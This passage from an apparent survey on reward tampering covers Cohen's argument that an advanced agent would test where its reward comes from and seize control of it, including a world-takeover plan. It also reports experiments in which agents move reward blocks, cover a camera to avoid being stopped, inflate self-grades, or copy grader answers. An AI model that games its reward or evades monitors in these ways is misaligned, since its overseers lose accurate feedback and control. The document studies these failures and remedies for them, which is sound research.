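One of the interviewers asks whether designers could show the agent some sheets of paper during training and tell it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the correction needs its own signal, such as a button. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "the reward is what the camera sees, as long as no one presses the button", which also fits all the data. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated than the original, and Cohen thinks it is worth studying whether enough such corrections could make an agent disregard it. Yudkowsky raises the same difficulty about any extra channel that reports tampering, since a sufficiently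 capable agent could eventually interfere with that channel too.

### Six assumptions

The magic box shows that an agent could form the proximal hypothesis and test it. To argue that a very advanced agent would do this, and that the result would be dangerous, Cohen needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen's example is an agent that plays one new video game after another, 50 times each, and has to spend the first few rounds of each game finding out what earns points.
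2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it gathers information when the information is worth the cost.
3. The agent does not start out regarding the distal hypothesis as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs little.
5. If the agent has a wide enough range of actions, some plan probably exists that would give it lasting control over its reward. Cohen has in mind a plan for taking over the world.
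6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win. Here the contest is over resources, which people need for things like growing food and the agent would use to protect its reward.

The first four assumptions support the conclusion that the agent will test the hypotheses and adopt the proximal one. The last two support the conclusion about danger. Someone could reject the last two and still expect small-scale tampering, but Cohen does not, because people would notice the tampering and switch the agent off. The fourth assumption, that the agent loses little by testing, is therefore less independent than it looks, since it fails if people react badly to the test.

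Cohen has also designed agents to break some of these assumptions. One is a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst result predicted by any hypothesis it finds plausible. It avoids plans unlike anything it has seen, which breaks the second assumption. Another design breaks the fifth assumption by sealing the agent and its human operator in a room together. The agent counts only the rewards it receives before the operator leaves.

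### When a test is worth making

The third and fourth assumptions are partly matters of degree, and the example of the office cleaning robot can show how much of each the argument needs. Suppose the robot has 100 steps left and earns 0.8 per step by cleaning. It assigns probability $p$ to the hypothesis that the camera image determines its reward. If so, holding a picture of a clean floor in front of the lens earns 1 per step. Otherwise, the picture earns nothing. The robot can try the picture for one step and then take it down.

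Without a test, the robot expects 80. If it tests at the first step and the image does count, it earns 1 at every step, or 100 in total. If the image doesn't count, it loses one step and cleans for the other 99, which earns 79.2. The test is worth making when

$$100p+79.2(1-p)>80,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{0.8}{20.8}\approx 0.038$$

So a suspicion of about 4 per cent is enough to justify the test. The threshold is this low because the robot can learn from the test and go back to cleaning. If it had to choose either cleaning or the picture for all 100 steps, it would choose the picture only if $p$ were above 80 per cent.

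A longer horizon lowers the threshold, as with a trial of the delusion box. The threshold is 44 per cent with 5 steps left and 0.4 per cent with 1,000. Cohen therefore suggests "myopic" agents, which count only the next few rewards, as one way to break the fourth assumption.

But even with a long horizon, the robot won't test if its prior against the proximal hypothesis is strong enough. With $N$ steps left, it tests when the odds of the proximal hypothesis are better than 4 to $N$. Under AIXI's weighting, each extra bit in the description of a hypothesis halves its weight. A robot with 100 steps will therefore test a proximal hypothesis that takes up to 4 bits more to describe than the distal one. Each doubling of the horizon adds one bit, so a million steps allow only 17 extra bits.

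Cohen gives chess as a case where the third assumption fails. "I get a reward when I win" is much simpler than "I am on Earth, where a computer simulates a game of chess and rewards me when it judges that I have won." The second description might need hundreds of extra bits, and a program that weighed hypotheses by their simplicity would never use a move to test it. An office robot, by contrast, already needs a model of objects, cameras and computers to do its work, so the proximal hypothesis may add only a few bits.

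The calculation so far assumes that no one objects to the test. If there is a 10 per cent chance that someone sees the picture go up and switches the robot off for good, the threshold for testing at the first step rises from 4 per cent to about 46 per cent. Even very imperfect supervision can therefore deter a robot with ordinary abilities. Cohen's argument concerns agents that could avoid being caught or prevent the shutdown.

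### Rewards that could be false anywhere

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ask a more general question. Suppose any state of the world might give a false reward, for any reason, including a broken sensor or a software bug. They write $\dot R(s)$ for the true reward in state $s$ and $\hat R(s)$ for the reward the agent observes. A corruption function $C_s$ connects the two:

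$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

Regret measures an agent's performance by how much less true reward it collects than it would if it knew everything about the world and followed the best policy.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. In a simple version, the robot has 100 steps, and its sensor shows a reward of 1 for standing in the shower and 0 for baking cakes. The sensor is right in one possible world, while in another the true rewards are reversed. The robot sees the same thing in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends $x$ steps in the shower, its regret is $100-x$ in the first world and $x$ in the second. Whatever it does, its regret in at least one of the worlds is therefore 50 or more, which is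 at least half the regret of the worst possible policy.

Everitt and colleagues prove this in general. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof uses the same reversal, pairing each world with another in which each true reward $\dot R(s)$ becomes $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. An agent's total true rewards in the two worlds always add up to the same amount, so raising one lowers the other equally.

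Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any link between what the agent sees and what is true. A real designer usually knows more than that, so Everitt and colleagues make the generous assumptions that the agent can go anywhere and stay there, that most states have fairly high true rewards, and that only a few states give false rewards. They then consider a Bayesian agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, much as *value reinforcement learning* does in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*.

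This agent can still do almost as badly as possible. It visits every state and settles in the one that looks best. In some world that fits all its observations, that state has the lowest true reward, and a state that looked bad is really worth 1. This requires false rewards in only two states. If ten states might show false rewards, the agent's regret approaches 0.9 per step. This is again a worst case, and a typical agent would not necessarily lose so much. But treating reward as evidence doesn't protect an agent that has no way to check the evidence.

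Everitt and colleagues propose to solve this problem by letting the agent learn about a state while it is in another one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns what the shower is worth only by standing in the shower, where the sensor fails. But it could also hear a story about showers, or receive a person's careful assessment of the shower while it is in the kitchen. If at most $q$ places give false reports, and the robot can learn about each state from more than $2q$ places, a majority vote always gives the true reward. With one unreliable place, three places to learn about each state are enough. A single place that the designers know to be safe also works.

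This guarantee requires a limit on how much can go wrong, and an agent that can tamper may be able to exceed that limit. For example, three cameras pointed at the magic box give no protection if all three send their images to a computer the agent can reach.

Yudkowsky considers two other ways to supply what the rewards leave out. In the first, the designers identify the intended cause of the reward, such as the apricot, while the agent is passive and can't interfere. The agent then keeps pursuing that cause as its abilities grow. In the second, the designers give the agent a series of new ways to fake its reward, along with a signal that marks the fakes. They then turn off the signal and see whether the agent has learned to avoid fakes in general. Yudkowsky thinks the second is easier to try but less promising, because the agent might learn only to avoid its own interference. If somebody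 else began pressing the button, he would trust an agent more if it had identified the apricot as its goal.

### Whether training produces an agent that pursues reward

All of this concerns agents that plan for reward or try to find out what it stands for. The main objection to Cohen's argument is that training may not produce such agents. A host of Hear This Idea raises it by citing Alex Turner, the AI safety researcher who wrote the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

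Turner starts from what reward does in common training methods. In policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, a basic update is

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_t\mid H_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The update makes the action $A_t$ more likely in similar situations if the return $G_t$ that followed was high. So reward sets the direction and size of a change to the policy, but the formula doesn't require the policy to represent reward or aim at it.

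Suppose the cleaning robot earned all its rewards in training by finding dirt and sweeping it up. Training strengthened the processes that recognise dirt and move the brush. It never strengthened covering the lens with a picture, because the robot never did that. The robot may later discover that a picture would produce high rewards, but this fact about its training gives it no motive to put one up.

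Turner adds several arguments. Selecting agents for high reward also selects, just as strongly, for everything that accompanied reward in training, such as clean floors. Evolution selected humans for their number of descendants, yet few people try to maximise that number. An agent that already aims at clean floors also has a reason to leave the picture alone, since each reward for tampering would make it more likely to tamper and less likely to clean. The theorems which guarantee that learning ends in the best possible policy assume that the agent tries everything often enough, but a real robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

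Turner accepts that AIXI would tamper with its reward. The disagreement is over whether we can learn much from AIXI about the agents that people actually train.

Policy-gradient agents need not plan at all. Steven Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that even an agent with an explicit planner need not pursue reward. A planning agent can't look up the true reward of a future it is only imagining, so it has to use a learned estimate of how good each outcome would be. Byrnes calls the contents of this estimate the agent's desires. A separate and much simpler process compares the expected reward $\hat r$ with the actual reward $r$ and edits the desires to reduce the error, $r-\hat r$. The system as a whole may maximise reward, but the planner pursues whatever desires these edits have produced.

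Early learning then has an advantage, which Byrnes calls "finders keepers". A child learns that eating candy is rewarding and finds out years later that certain brain signals accompany the same reward. The child's desire for candy already predicts the reward, so the prediction error is 0 and no desire for the brain signals forms. Similarly, a robot that came to value clean floors before it understood its camera would have no error to correct. But if a picture fell in front of the lens while the floor was dirty, the robot would expect a reward of 0 and receive 1. The editing process might then credit the picture.

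Byrnes leaves open how often this would happen. It depends partly on timing, since the process may credit whatever came just before the reward, and partly on whether the learning method favours simple functions of the senses, which would help the proximal hypothesis. Byrnes thinks the agent is more likely to develop a weak drive towards reward, which competes with its other desires, than one strong enough to exclude them.

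### Cohen's replies

Cohen's main reply is that an agent can't do some tasks well without working out where reward comes from. An agent that plays a series of new video games must treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of what it should be doing. It then has a reason to influence that observation, and Cohen expects it to try. The same argument applies if its target is called "success" or "a high score" instead of "reward".

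This reply is strongest for agents that keep learning their task from rewards while they work, and weaker for a robot with a fixed policy that has only ever cleaned floors. Even for the game player, the last step isn't automatic, because people use the score to learn a new game without wanting to tape a picture of a higher score to the screen.

Cohen replies that an agent that "just wants to win at chess" is one that is certain that reward comes from winning. Turner's clean-floor robot could likewise be an agent with a very strong prior in favour of the distal hypothesis. On this reading, Turner is denying Cohen's third assumption, and the question is whether training would produce so strong a prior in an agent with general abilities. Cohen doubts it, because an agent that dismisses plausible hypotheses should do worse when circumstances change. For example, an agent that has always found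 the star on the right of the screen needs to revise its idea of the goal if the star moves to the left.

Cohen replies that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser that learns only from lives people have actually lived. Sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted people to them. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can train a policy on imagined situations, including ones in which the usual route to reward no longer works. Such training also weakens Turner's point about exploration, because a robot that has never covered its lens might still learn to do so from imagined trials if its model of the world includes the camera and the scoring program.

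In 2025, Turner withdrew the argument that an agent forms its goals before it has any idea of reward, as one that no longer held for language models. These models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen a tendency to seek it. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it unprompted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by contrast, still bases its argument on an agent that maximises its total reward.

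In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx proposes a view between these two, describing agents for which a hidden quantity determines what is valuable and rewards are observations of that quantity. Other information can then change what the agent values, as when someone who wants a donut reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less. De Font Reaulx agrees with Turner that reward need not be the target. But such an agent still has to infer the hidden quantity from signals, and Cohen's problem starts with that inference.

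### What would decide the dispute

The two sides predict different choices when an agent can get reward or do the task, but not both. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, the cleaning robot could choose between a picture that earns it 1 per step while the floor stays dirty and cleaning the floor while the scoring program is off. The test would count only if the robot understood both options and no one had told it to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.

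Turner would concede the empirical point if a system trained by standard methods chose reward more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks and interfered with the reward signal itself. Finding a loophole in the task, such as staying beside the one clean corner, would not count.

Experiments have begun to measure how often agents tamper, but it would be more informative to learn what makes them tamper more or less. If Cohen is right, tampering should become more common as the horizon grows and as tests become easier to run, even in agents that never tampered during training. If Turner is right, tampering should depend mainly on whether the agent stumbled on it early, before it had other goals. A robot with the kind of weak drive Byrnes expects would give up a little cleaning for a lot of reward but would refuse to stop cleaning altogether.

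A commenter on Turner's essay proposed an experiment in a simple grid world. The agent does an easy task near its starting point. An automatic system later sets some buttons elsewhere on the grid, and their pattern determines the reward. The pattern reflects whether the agent did the task in 99 per cent of cases and is random in the rest, so an agent that learned to set the buttons itself could get slightly more reward. The commenter expected agents trained by plain gradient descent to do the task and ignore the buttons, provided that pressing them at random was likely to reduce the reward. The commenter also expected a sizeable fraction of planning agents to learn to set the buttons, and agents designed to explore thoroughly to do so more often. Turner broadly agreed but doubted that even the thorough explorers would be reward optimisers.

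## Experiments in which agents can reach their own sensors or reward

Cohen and Turner disagree about what a trained agent would do if it could reach its own reward. Several research groups have built agents that can, mostly in small simulated worlds, but the results are easy to overinterpret. In some experiments the agent corrupts its own inputs, and in others it only exploits a badly chosen reward. Some agents learned how to do this by trial and error, while others started with a model that already included the method or had a button that carried it out.

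### Early gridworlds

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, put a scaled-down version of AIXI into a small maze. A dispenser hidden on one square gave out rewards. Another square let the agent modify its own sensors, after which every percept carried a reward of about $10^{16}$, the largest whole number the programming language could safely handle. The agent planned six steps ahead. It searched for the dispenser until the sensor-modifying square came within six steps, then went straight to that square. Afterwards it had no reason to prefer one action to another.

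The agent's candidate models of the maze seem to have differed only in where they placed the dispenser, so the agent presumably knew what the special square did before reaching it. The demonstration therefore shows a reward-maximising planner using a delusion box it already knows about, rather than discovering one.

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of test environments published by Jan Leike and colleagues in 2017, includes a tomato-watering task. The agent is supposed to water tomato plants and gets reward for plants that look watered. When it steps on a square containing a bucket, every plant looks watered. A hidden score counts the plants that really have water. Using the bucket is input tampering because the agent falsifies the observation that determines its reward, without watering the plants.

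In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models a text version of this task. Each model played 100 episodes of at most 50 steps. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 10.72 and 3.64. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, so it apparently never benefited from the bucket.

Çağatan and Zhao describe the gaps as consistent with exploiting the observation channel, but the evidence for deliberate tampering is weak. The prompts described the grid and the available actions but not the goal, so a model could have stepped on the bucket without knowing that the plants needed water. A model that stayed on the bucket would also have received far more observed reward, since the estimated maximum is about 55.

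Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on a boat race, but not on the tomato task. In the race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction and is supposed to complete laps. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned from training alone to step back and forth over a single arrow. Their observed reward rose to about 22, while the hidden score ended near 0. This is reward hacking rather than sensor tampering, because the boat really does cross the arrow each time.

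### A reward made of movable blocks

In most simulated environments, the simulator passes the reward directly to the learning algorithm, and the agent cannot change it on the way. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removed this protection. In its 3D environments, the reward exists only as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push, carry or throw.

At each step, a program calculates the reward and records it by moving one of the blocks, the offset block, to a corresponding distance from the original position of the other, the base block. The agent then reads its reward from the current distance between the two blocks.

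Suppose the base block stands at position 0 and the reward is 1, so the program puts the offset block at position 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to position 5, it reads a reward of 5, but the program puts the block back the next time it records a reward. If the agent instead drags the base block once to position −4, it reads every later reward as 4 too high, because the program still places the offset block relative to 0.

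In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a REALab task called Unlock Door. A large room contains small apples worth 1 each, and a bigger apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the bigger apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first.

The experimenters scored each agent by the apples it actually collected. They counted an episode as tampering if the reward the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the reward the program had recorded. A standard reinforcement learning agent tampered in 78 per cent of episodes and had a mean return of 1.0, compared with 14.8 for an agent trained with a secure reward.

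The secure agent also "tampered" in 6 per cent of episodes, although it had nothing to gain from the blocks. It probably knocked into them on its way to the apples. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from a failure to keep the mechanism working, and they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline like this one. Clumsiness alone would therefore produce a rate of about 6 per cent.

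The standard agent ignored the apples, went directly to the blocks and carried them to new places. It learned to do this without being shown that it would bring reward. The returns it observed were roughly 300 times the secure agent's.

This is the same kind of input tampering that Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent performs, with only the reward falsified. But REALab makes it fairly easy for an agent to discover the tampering, because the blocks are ordinary objects in the room and an agent that bumps into one sees its reward change at once. A cleaning robot that has to find a picture, carry it to the camera and fix it in place gets no such feedback until the picture is in place.

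Adding a learned detector that penalised the agent for apparent tampering did not solve the problem.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the agent asks for feedback on one action and takes another. The feedback is a supervisor's numerical rating of the action, based on all its expected consequences, including distant ones. The agent can therefore choose whatever action has the highest approval now, without adding up future rewards.

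In an ordinary approval method, the supervisor rates the action that the agent takes. If the agent drags a block, it corrupts the rating of that very action, and the learning algorithm concludes that dragging blocks is good. Decoupled approval breaks this connection. The policy-gradient version works as follows:

1. Set the adjustable parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ to 0.
2. Repeat the remaining steps for as long as training lasts.
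3. Observe the current state $s$.
4. Draw an action $a$ from the policy. Separately, draw a query $k$ from the same policy. The query is also an action, but the agent only asks about it.
5. Take action $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$. The supervisor rates the query, and the true rating is $\delta(s,k)$. The agent reads a possibly corrupted rating, $\tilde d = c(s',k,\delta(s,k))$, where $c$ is the corruption function.
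6. Update the policy with a small step size $\alpha$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$$

The update credits the rating to the query $k$, not to the action $a$, even if $a$ raised the rating. If the algorithm used the same action for $k$ and $a$ in step 4, it would be an ordinary policy-gradient method.

The guarantee depends on an assumption about the corruption. Tampering may add any amount to the rating, but it must add the same amount whatever the agent asked about:

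$$c(s',k,d)=d+c_{s'}$$

The added amount $c_{s'}$ depends on the state of the world and not on the query.

Suppose a robot either cleans or drags a block, with equal probability. The supervisor's true rating is 1 for cleaning and 0 for dragging. Dragging a block adds 10 to whatever rating the robot reads next. The robot can then read four different ratings:

| | Robot cleans | Robot drags the block | Average |
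|---|---|---|---|
| It asked about cleaning | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| It asked about dragging | 0 | 10 | 5 |

An ordinary approval method collects ratings only for the action the robot took, so it compares a rating of 1 for cleaning with a rating of 10 for dragging the block, and the robot learns to drag the block. Decoupled approval compares the average ratings, 6 for cleaning and 5 for dragging. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so cleaning stays ahead by 1, as in the supervisor's true ratings.

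The same cancellation happens in the gradient. The average update, leaving out the step size, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

The last term splits into a product because $s'$ depends on the action taken, and the agent drew that action independently of the query. The second factor is always 0 because the probabilities of all queries add up to 1, so any change to the policy that makes some queries more likely makes others less likely by the same total. This leaves the update that the agent would have received without any corruption. Individual updates can still be far off, so large corruptions add noise even though they don't change the average direction.

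An advantage of this method is that the supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering. In the example, the supervisor only needs to see that dragging cleans nothing and give it a 0. But the method doesn't make the agent protect its feedback. If the best route to the dirt runs through the blocks, the robot will knock them over.

Uesato and colleagues note that many realistic kinds of corruption break their assumption. A picture in front of a lens, for example, replaces the feedback instead of adding to it. If the robot reads a rating of 1 for every query while the picture is up, these ratings also cancel on average. The robot learns only from the remaining ratings, and learns nothing if the picture never comes down. Tampering that favours some queries over others is more dangerous. If an agent persuades its supervisor to like one action, queries about that action get higher ratings than they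 should, and decoupling doesn't remove the difference.

Uesato and colleagues tested two learning methods on Unlock Door, policy gradients and Q-learning, which learns a value for each action:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
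| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval matched the secure agent's tampering rate and came close to its return. Most of its improvement over the standard agent came from short-sighted approval, which reduced tampering from 78 to 18 per cent even without decoupling. Agents with short-sighted approval alone tampered only when the task happened to bring them next to a block, because they had no reason to walk across the room to tamper later. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

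The approval in these experiments came from a neural network rather than from people. The network had already learned the task with access to the true rewards, so it could accurately rate every action. The experiment also suits the assumption unusually well, because moving the base block adds the same amount to every later reading. Each result averages only two training runs, although the returns varied little between them. The standard agent's tampering rate varied more, by 20 per cent across three runs.

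### Blocking the camera

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, also combine a short-sighted agent with a far-sighted supervisor. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent maximises the sum of its immediate reward $r^I$ and the supervisor's approval $r^A$:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big]$$

The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the supervisor approves of each step in advance.

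One of their tests, Camera Dropbox, is a small gridworld with two blocks and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one block into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each block in the hole and loses 0.01 per step. If it first blocks the camera's view with one block, it can push both into the hole. The second block's reward offsets the penalty for 100 extra steps, so blocking the camera easily increases the total reward.

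An agent that planned over a long horizon blocked the camera and scored twice. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one block and stopped. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for this but too short for the agent to plan to block the camera.

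*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction of this work, calls the task a clean analogue of sensor tampering. It differs slightly from the usual form of input tampering, in which the false observation produces the reward. Here, each reward is for a block that really went into the hole. The camera only determines when the episode ends, so the agent covers it to avoid being stopped.

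The agent also didn't have to discover how to tamper. In the main experiment, Farquhar and colleagues calculated its policy with value iteration, which works out the best action in every state from a complete description of the environment. The result is good evidence about incentives, and it agrees with Cohen's view that a longer horizon makes tampering more attractive. It is only weak evidence about whether an agent that learns by trial and error would learn to tamper.

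Another of their experiments comes closer to that question. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward when the code passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code could pass. Its reward went up, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. Training with MONA gave a lower measured reward and better programs. The model found the trick during training, although the experimenters had first told it to act as a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve. This is reward hacking with an element of tampering, since the model weakened the tests that determined its reward, but writing those tests was part of its assigned task.

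MONA doesn't help if the trick takes only one step. A robot that could cover its lens with a single movement and collect its reward immediately would still do so unless the supervisor disapproved strongly enough. The supervisor also has to judge plans without looking at how they turn out. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that summarised loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality. The model then decided on the loan. Ordinary training taught it to hint at the nationality through the tone of the summary. MONA prevented this, but the hints came back when the experimenters based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of a model made from each summary.

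They do not recommend the method for current systems, because it prevents an agent from learning excellent strategies that its supervisor fails to understand, as well as harmful ones.

### A reset button that isn't worth much

In REALab and Camera Dropbox, the agent earns more by tampering than by doing the task as intended. Metoyer tried limiting what tampering could earn. Metoyer's agent moves around a grid and has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It gets up to 1 for reaching the goal. It also has internal needs to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with time and falls when the agent satisfies it. The total drive $D$ is the sum of the squares of the needs, and the agent earns extra reward whenever $D$ falls.

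All three needs start at 0.5, so the drive starts at 0.75. If $D_t$ is the drive at step $t$, the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T\le 0.75$$

All the values in between cancel, so the agent cannot earn more than 0.75 from its needs, however it behaves.

Metoyer then made one of the agent's seven actions a button that resets all the needs to 0. Pressing it at the start gives the full 0.75 immediately, and later presses give very little. The agent should press it once or twice and then go to the goal. In all 200 layouts, the best such plan returned at least 1.46, with later rewards slightly discounted, while an agent that never reached the goal could get at most 0.75.

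The agents didn't learn this. Metoyer trained them with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. With the button available, they learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They learned a second task in none of the 20 runs with the button and all 20 without it.

The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, unlike that of Olds and Milner's rats, which pressed their lever compulsively. When the needs grew slowly, the agents pressed the button on 6 to 10 per cent of steps, less often than the 14 per cent expected from choosing among seven actions at random. They usually picked up the key but rarely opened the door.

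One likely reason is that resetting the needs removes most of the reward for picking up the key and opening the door, which would otherwise guide the agent towards the goal. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no needs, rewarded only for reaching the goal, solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with needs and a free button solved it in 1 of 20 in the matching setting.

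A penalty of 0.1 per press restored performance on the task in all 20 runs, whereas a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only 3. Designers can use this remedy only if they already know which action tampers with the input. The experiment demonstrates input tampering but is weak evidence about how agents discover it, since even a random agent presses the button within a few steps. More usefully, it shows that an opportunity to tamper can make an agent fail at its task even when the best policy would still do the task.

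### Language models that set or see their own reward

Africa and Ting tested their argument about tampering by letting language models grade their own work. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in a sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

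- **Control**: the model answers, and its reward is an external score for the answer.
- **Honest**: the model also grades its answer from 0 to 1, but its reward is still the external score.
- **Selfgrade**: the grade that the model gives itself is its reward.

In the Selfgrade condition, where models graded themselves, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while the external score stayed around 0.05. The external score was about 0.20 in the Control condition, so the models that graded themselves wrote worse summaries.

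The reward caused only part of the inflation. Grades for summaries exceeded the external scores by about 0.92 on average in the Selfgrade condition, and by about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where a high grade earned nothing. The reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the gap, and the rest is ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, the gap was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward, and close to zero or negative when it wasn't. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75 per cent of the answers right, so a model can inflate its grades and still do the task.

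This is a minimal form of input tampering, in which the model itself writes the observation that determines its reward. No one told the models to inflate their grades, but they hardly had to discover anything to do so. Whenever a model happened to give itself a higher grade, the update made high grades more likely. This would happen even if the model did not know that the grade was its reward.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, trained models in MoneyWorld, an artificial environment where models can see a measure of their reward, such as a balance or a score on a dashboard, but don't set it. The trained models pursued the displayed payoff in new domains at the expense of the real task. When the experimenters rewrote the display, the models followed it. Models trained without the display stayed honest.

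The training tasks concerned money and had no safety content. Even so, when the dashboard rewarded an unsafe action, a trained model chose it over a safe action that it otherwise always took. It returned to the safe action when Che and Wu hid the dashboard. This is reward hacking rather than input tampering, because the experimenters changed the display and the model only followed it. Training had also rewarded the models for following the display. Still, the experiment shows that training can tie a model's behaviour to a sign of reward instead of to the task, which bears on the dispute over whether agents pursue reward at all.

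A third experiment produced behaviour like that of Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which would rather watch an unchanging screen than a busy office. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports on language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters that worked through household tasks in a text environment. The experimenters gave the models extra reward for predicting their next observation, hoping to improve their memory. In every run, prediction accuracy approached 100 per cent, success at the tasks fell to zero, and each episode continued until time ran out. The models found this behaviour unaided. Getting nothing done made their observations predictable without a delusion box or any change to their sensors.

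### Coding agents

Most of the recent evidence about the strongest models comes from programming, where hidden tests usually decide the agent's score. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), frontier coding agents often exploit the evaluation setup instead of solving the task. In the cases it collects, some agents copied a grader's answers, and others searched a project's version history for the later change that fixed the bug. The agents found these shortcuts themselves, but looking up answers leaves the grader and its inputs intact, so this is reward hacking without tampering.

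*FrontierRefactor* (2026) measures how much such shortcuts can matter. In this benchmark, agents reorganise existing programs to make them run faster. Its designers switched off individual safeguards and recalculated the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. When trials were no longer isolated from one another, success rates rose by about 12 percentage points, because programs could reuse results cached by earlier trials. Success rates rose by almost 9 points when the benchmark stopped scoring each program by its worst result across several kinds of test data. A program that does well on only one kind of data is again a case of reward hacking. The cache is harder to classify, because the clock correctly measures the very short time a program takes to look up a stored answer, but that time no longer reflects how fast the program can do the work.

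## When an agent takes its own actions as evidence

The agents that moved REALab's blocks or covered a camera got more reward by doing so, but a cleaning robot gains nothing from taking its own running brush as a sign of dirt. It makes this mistake because the human operator in its recordings mostly ran the brush on dirty patches. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) trace such auto-suggestive delusions to a hidden cause of the recorded actions, namely information that the operator had and the model lacks.

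### The prize and the frog

Their example is a game with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box that someone opens, and $o$ the result, which is +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog. An expert who knows $\theta$ always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

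The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. If the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there, since the expert would otherwise have opened box 2.

Now the model plays the game itself by sampling an action from its own predictions, which amounts to picking a box at random. Suppose it picks box 1. If it conditions on this pick, as it did on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

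$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\times\tfrac12}{1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12}=1$$

The model now assigns probability 1 to getting the prize, and it would have done the same if the agent had picked box 2, but the agent will find the frog half the time.

The model should treat its pick as an intervention instead. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a lawn sprinkler. Seeing that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes is evidence about the season, and so about rain, because the season affects both. Turning the sprinkler on yourself tells you nothing about the season. In the box game, the model's pick likewise says nothing about where the prize is, so $P(\theta=1\mid do(a=1))$ stays at 1/2, and

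$$P(o=+1\mid do(a=1))=1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12$$

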